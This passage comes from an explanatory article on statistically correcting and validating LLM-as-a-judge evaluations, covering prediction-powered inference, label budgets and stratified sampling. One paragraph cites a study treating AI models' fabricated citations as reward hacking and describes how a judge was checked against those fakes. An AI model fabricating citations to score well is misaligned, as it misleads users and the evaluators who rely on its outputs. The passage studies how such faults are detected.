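With the estimates from the expert's rechecks, sensitivity is 0.984 and specificity 0.803:

(0.70 + 0.803 − 1) / (0.984 + 0.803 − 1) = 0.64

Both cases use the same formula and the same verdicts from the judge, so the four-point difference comes entirely from the reference labels. Because the annotator was too lenient, a correction based on their labels leaves the rate too high.

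The correction is also less reliable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by *J*. At the group's *J* of 0.80, overestimating specificity by five points raises the corrected rate by between one and three points when the true rate is about 68%. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, *J* is 0.20, and the same overestimate can raise the corrected rate by several times as much. The formula can also give a rate below 0% or above 100%.

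Using one set of error rates to correct several systems can reverse a comparison while making the result look very certain, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose 70% of agent A's claims have enough evidence and 66% of agent B's do. On A's claims, the judge has the same error rates as in the original audit, but B writes more persuasively, and the judge's specificity on B's claims is only 0.70. The judge passes 71.6% of A's claims and 73.3% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 70% for A and 72% for B, which ranks the worse agent higher. Grading more claims would narrow the uncertainty around this wrong answer.

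The remedy is to collect human labels for several systems, as the National University of Singapore project on programming feedback did. According to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, labelling feedback from five models took people about 200 hours. A correction based on these labels reduced the largest error in the judge's results to 1.2%, about half the largest error under the best method of combining several judges.

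Sometimes the sample of outputs or annotators differs from the population that a team cares about. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes correcting for this by combining human ratings with ratings from a model told to answer as people with particular social and demographic traits. The group would face a simpler version of the problem if it audited only its software claims and then used the results to correct the pass rate for all 2,000 claims.

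### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. It takes four steps:

1. Average the judge's verdicts over all 2,000 claims, counting "sufficient" as 1 and "insufficient" as 0. The result is 0.70.
2. On each of the 200 labelled claims, subtract the judge's verdict from the human label. This gives +1 for the 6 claims that only the annotator passed, −1 for the 10 that only the judge passed, and 0 for the other 184.
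3. Average these differences: (6 − 10) / 200 = −0.02.
4. Add this to the judge's average: 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68.

In symbols, with *N* claims in total and *n* of them labelled,

corrected rate = (1/*N*) Σ *J*(*x*) + (1/*n*) Σ ( *H*(*x*) − *J*(*x*) )

where the first sum covers all the claims and the second only the labelled ones. If the labelled claims are a random sample, their average difference is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole collection. The judge can be biased without biasing the result.

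The group could also get 68% from the annotator's pass rate in the sample alone, but including the judge makes the estimate more precise. The annotator's labels alone give a 95% interval of about 6.5 points either way, and the combined estimate narrows this to about 4 points. The differences between the judge and the annotator are nearly all 0, so the average difference varies less from sample to sample than the annotator's pass rate does.

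Both corrections give 68% here because the judge happened to pass exactly 70% of the claims in both the sample and the whole collection, but the results generally differ a little. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct a new collection without new labels if the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference needs a random labelled sample from the collection itself, but it doesn't divide by *J*, so a weak judge doesn't make the estimate unstable.

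The annotator's leniency biases this correction too. If step 2 uses the adjudicated estimates instead, the average difference becomes about −6 points and the corrected rate becomes 64%.

A poor judge can still add noise, so Arawjo multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the method above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The weight depends on how well the judge's scores track the human labels. This is hard to estimate from a small sample, so Arawjo's software, *evalstats*, adjusts the weight for that uncertainty. The software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

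Arawjo's rule of thumb uses *ρ*², the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. By this rule, a judge is worth including if *ρ*² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the group's audit, *ρ*² is 0.66. The judge in the earlier example, which missed half of the insufficient claims, would fail the rule with a *ρ*² just under 0.20, even though it agreed with the annotator on 90% of claims.

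### How many human labels are enough?

The same quantity determines how many labels a team needs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects to the usual practice of collecting human ratings, reporting their agreement with the judge and then leaving them out of the main analysis. In Kim's design, the judge rates everything, people rate a random sample, and the final estimate uses both. If the judge's score directly replaces a missing human rating, the method amounts to prediction-powered inference.

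Kim starts from *n*\*, the number of human ratings that a team would need without a judge. The number it needs with one, *n*, follows from

1/*n*\* ≈ *ρ*²/*N* + (1 − *ρ*²)/*n*

Suppose a team would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and *ρ*² is 0.70. If the judge rates 2,000 items, the team needs 65 human ratings for the same precision. Having the judge rate more items can't reduce the number of human ratings needed below *n*\*(1 − *ρ*²), which is 60 here.

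More machine ratings help much only if the judge's ratings correlate strongly with human ratings. To match the precision of 100 human ratings alone, doubling the number of items the judge rates from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 33 to 25 when *ρ*² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 when it is 0.1.

By this formula, the group's 200 labels and 2,000 verdicts together give about the same precision as 500 human labels alone. To match the precision of 200 labels alone, the group would need to label only about 72 claims. Only about 23 of those would have insufficient evidence, so a sample large enough to correct the pass rate can still be too small to show how often the judge misses unsupported claims.

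The formula needs a value of *ρ*² before the study begins, usually from a pilot. If the group had expected 0.80, it would have planned for 44 labels. At the true value of 0.66, those 44 labels would have given the precision of about 124 human labels instead of the intended 200. Kim also treats human ratings as the gold standard, so the formula does not account for annotators' mistakes.

### Which claims to label

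Kim recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. In one example, a judge rates two groups of 500 items, with a *ρ*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match 200 human ratings, a team needs 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings. The saving is usually modest. It reaches 12.9% when *ρ*² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, but is barely 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

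Labelling more items from a rare or suspicious group can make faults much easier to find. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic checker and a model judge to decide whether citations were real. In a first validation, the system matched blind human labels 96% of the time, above the study's pass mark of 90%. But this result couldn't distinguish the system from one that called every citation real.

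The researchers then labelled 150 more citations, deliberately including many suspected fakes. The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it had overruled the checker and accepted a citation, and in 48 of the 60 where it had called a citation fabricated. The results were worst for citations that the checker had accepted and the judge had never seen. Only 12 of 20 were correctly labelled as real, so the researchers had the judge check those citations too. Even a much larger first sample might not have exposed this fault as clearly.

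A team that samples this way has to reweight the results, as with the balanced medical audit. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of the personal questions people ask chatbots, used a sample that overrepresented the rarer kinds of question. The judge agreed with one expert on 75% of the sample and with the other on 72%. Reweighted to the natural mix of questions, these figures rose to 89% and 78%. In search, *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues, 2026) also proposes sampling separately from different groups when checking whether models can tell which documents are relevant.

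Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, choose items in a different way. Their method uses other models as stand-ins for the missing human labels:

1. The judge and several other models score every item.
2. The team calculates how closely the judge's scores match the other models' scores over the whole collection.
3. It draws a number of random subsets, 20 in the main experiments, each as large as the labelling budget allows.
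4. It picks the subset in which the judge's match with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole collection.
5. People label that subset, and the team calculates how well the judge matches them.

On 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error in estimating a judge's reliability by 18.7% compared with random selection, so teams would need 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. On one medical dataset, that would save up to $1,041.67 in experts' time. The advantage was smaller when the task was only to decide whether a judge was above a pass mark, where the method beat random selection about 65% of the time.

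Unell and colleagues accept some bias in return for a smaller average error. Their method works if a subset typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. This may not hold when the models share mistakes that people don't make. The method also estimates the judge's correlation with people, not the share of claims with enough evidence. The research group should therefore choose its main sample at random, with known probabilities, if it wants to correct its 70% pass rate.

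### Choosing a judge and testing it on the same labels

Suppose the group tries ten prompts on its 200 labelled claims and keeps the one that agrees best with the annotator. If every prompt has a true agreement rate of 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 93% on average. The extra three points are luck and won't carry over to the other 1,800 claims. Prompts for the same model usually share many mistakes, which makes this inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

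The problem also makes the correction unreliable. If the group adjusts the prompt until the judge passes as many of the labelled claims as the annotator did, the average difference between their verdicts on those claims will be zero. Prediction-powered inference will then leave the judge's pass rate unchanged, even if the judge is still too lenient on the other claims. Arawjo notes that systems for building model judges rarely separate the labels used to improve a judge from those used to validate it, although machine-learning researchers routinely do so for other models.

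With 300 readings to spend, the group could use one set of claims to settle the criterion and the prompt, and a new random set for the audit:

| Purpose | Readings |
|---|---|
| Two labels on each of 40 claims, to improve the criterion and choose the prompt | 80 |
| One label on each of 140 new claims, to validate the judge and correct the pass rate | 140 |
| A second label on 50 of the new claims | 50 |
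| Expert rechecks of 30 of those 50 | 30 |

The group should freeze the judge before anyone labels the new claims. If they disagreed as often as in the original audit, the judge and the two annotators would differ on about 9 of the 50 shared claims. The expert could recheck all of these, plus a random 21 of the others. Even if the expert found no mistakes in those 21, all three raters could still be wrong on as many as 13% of the claims they agree on.
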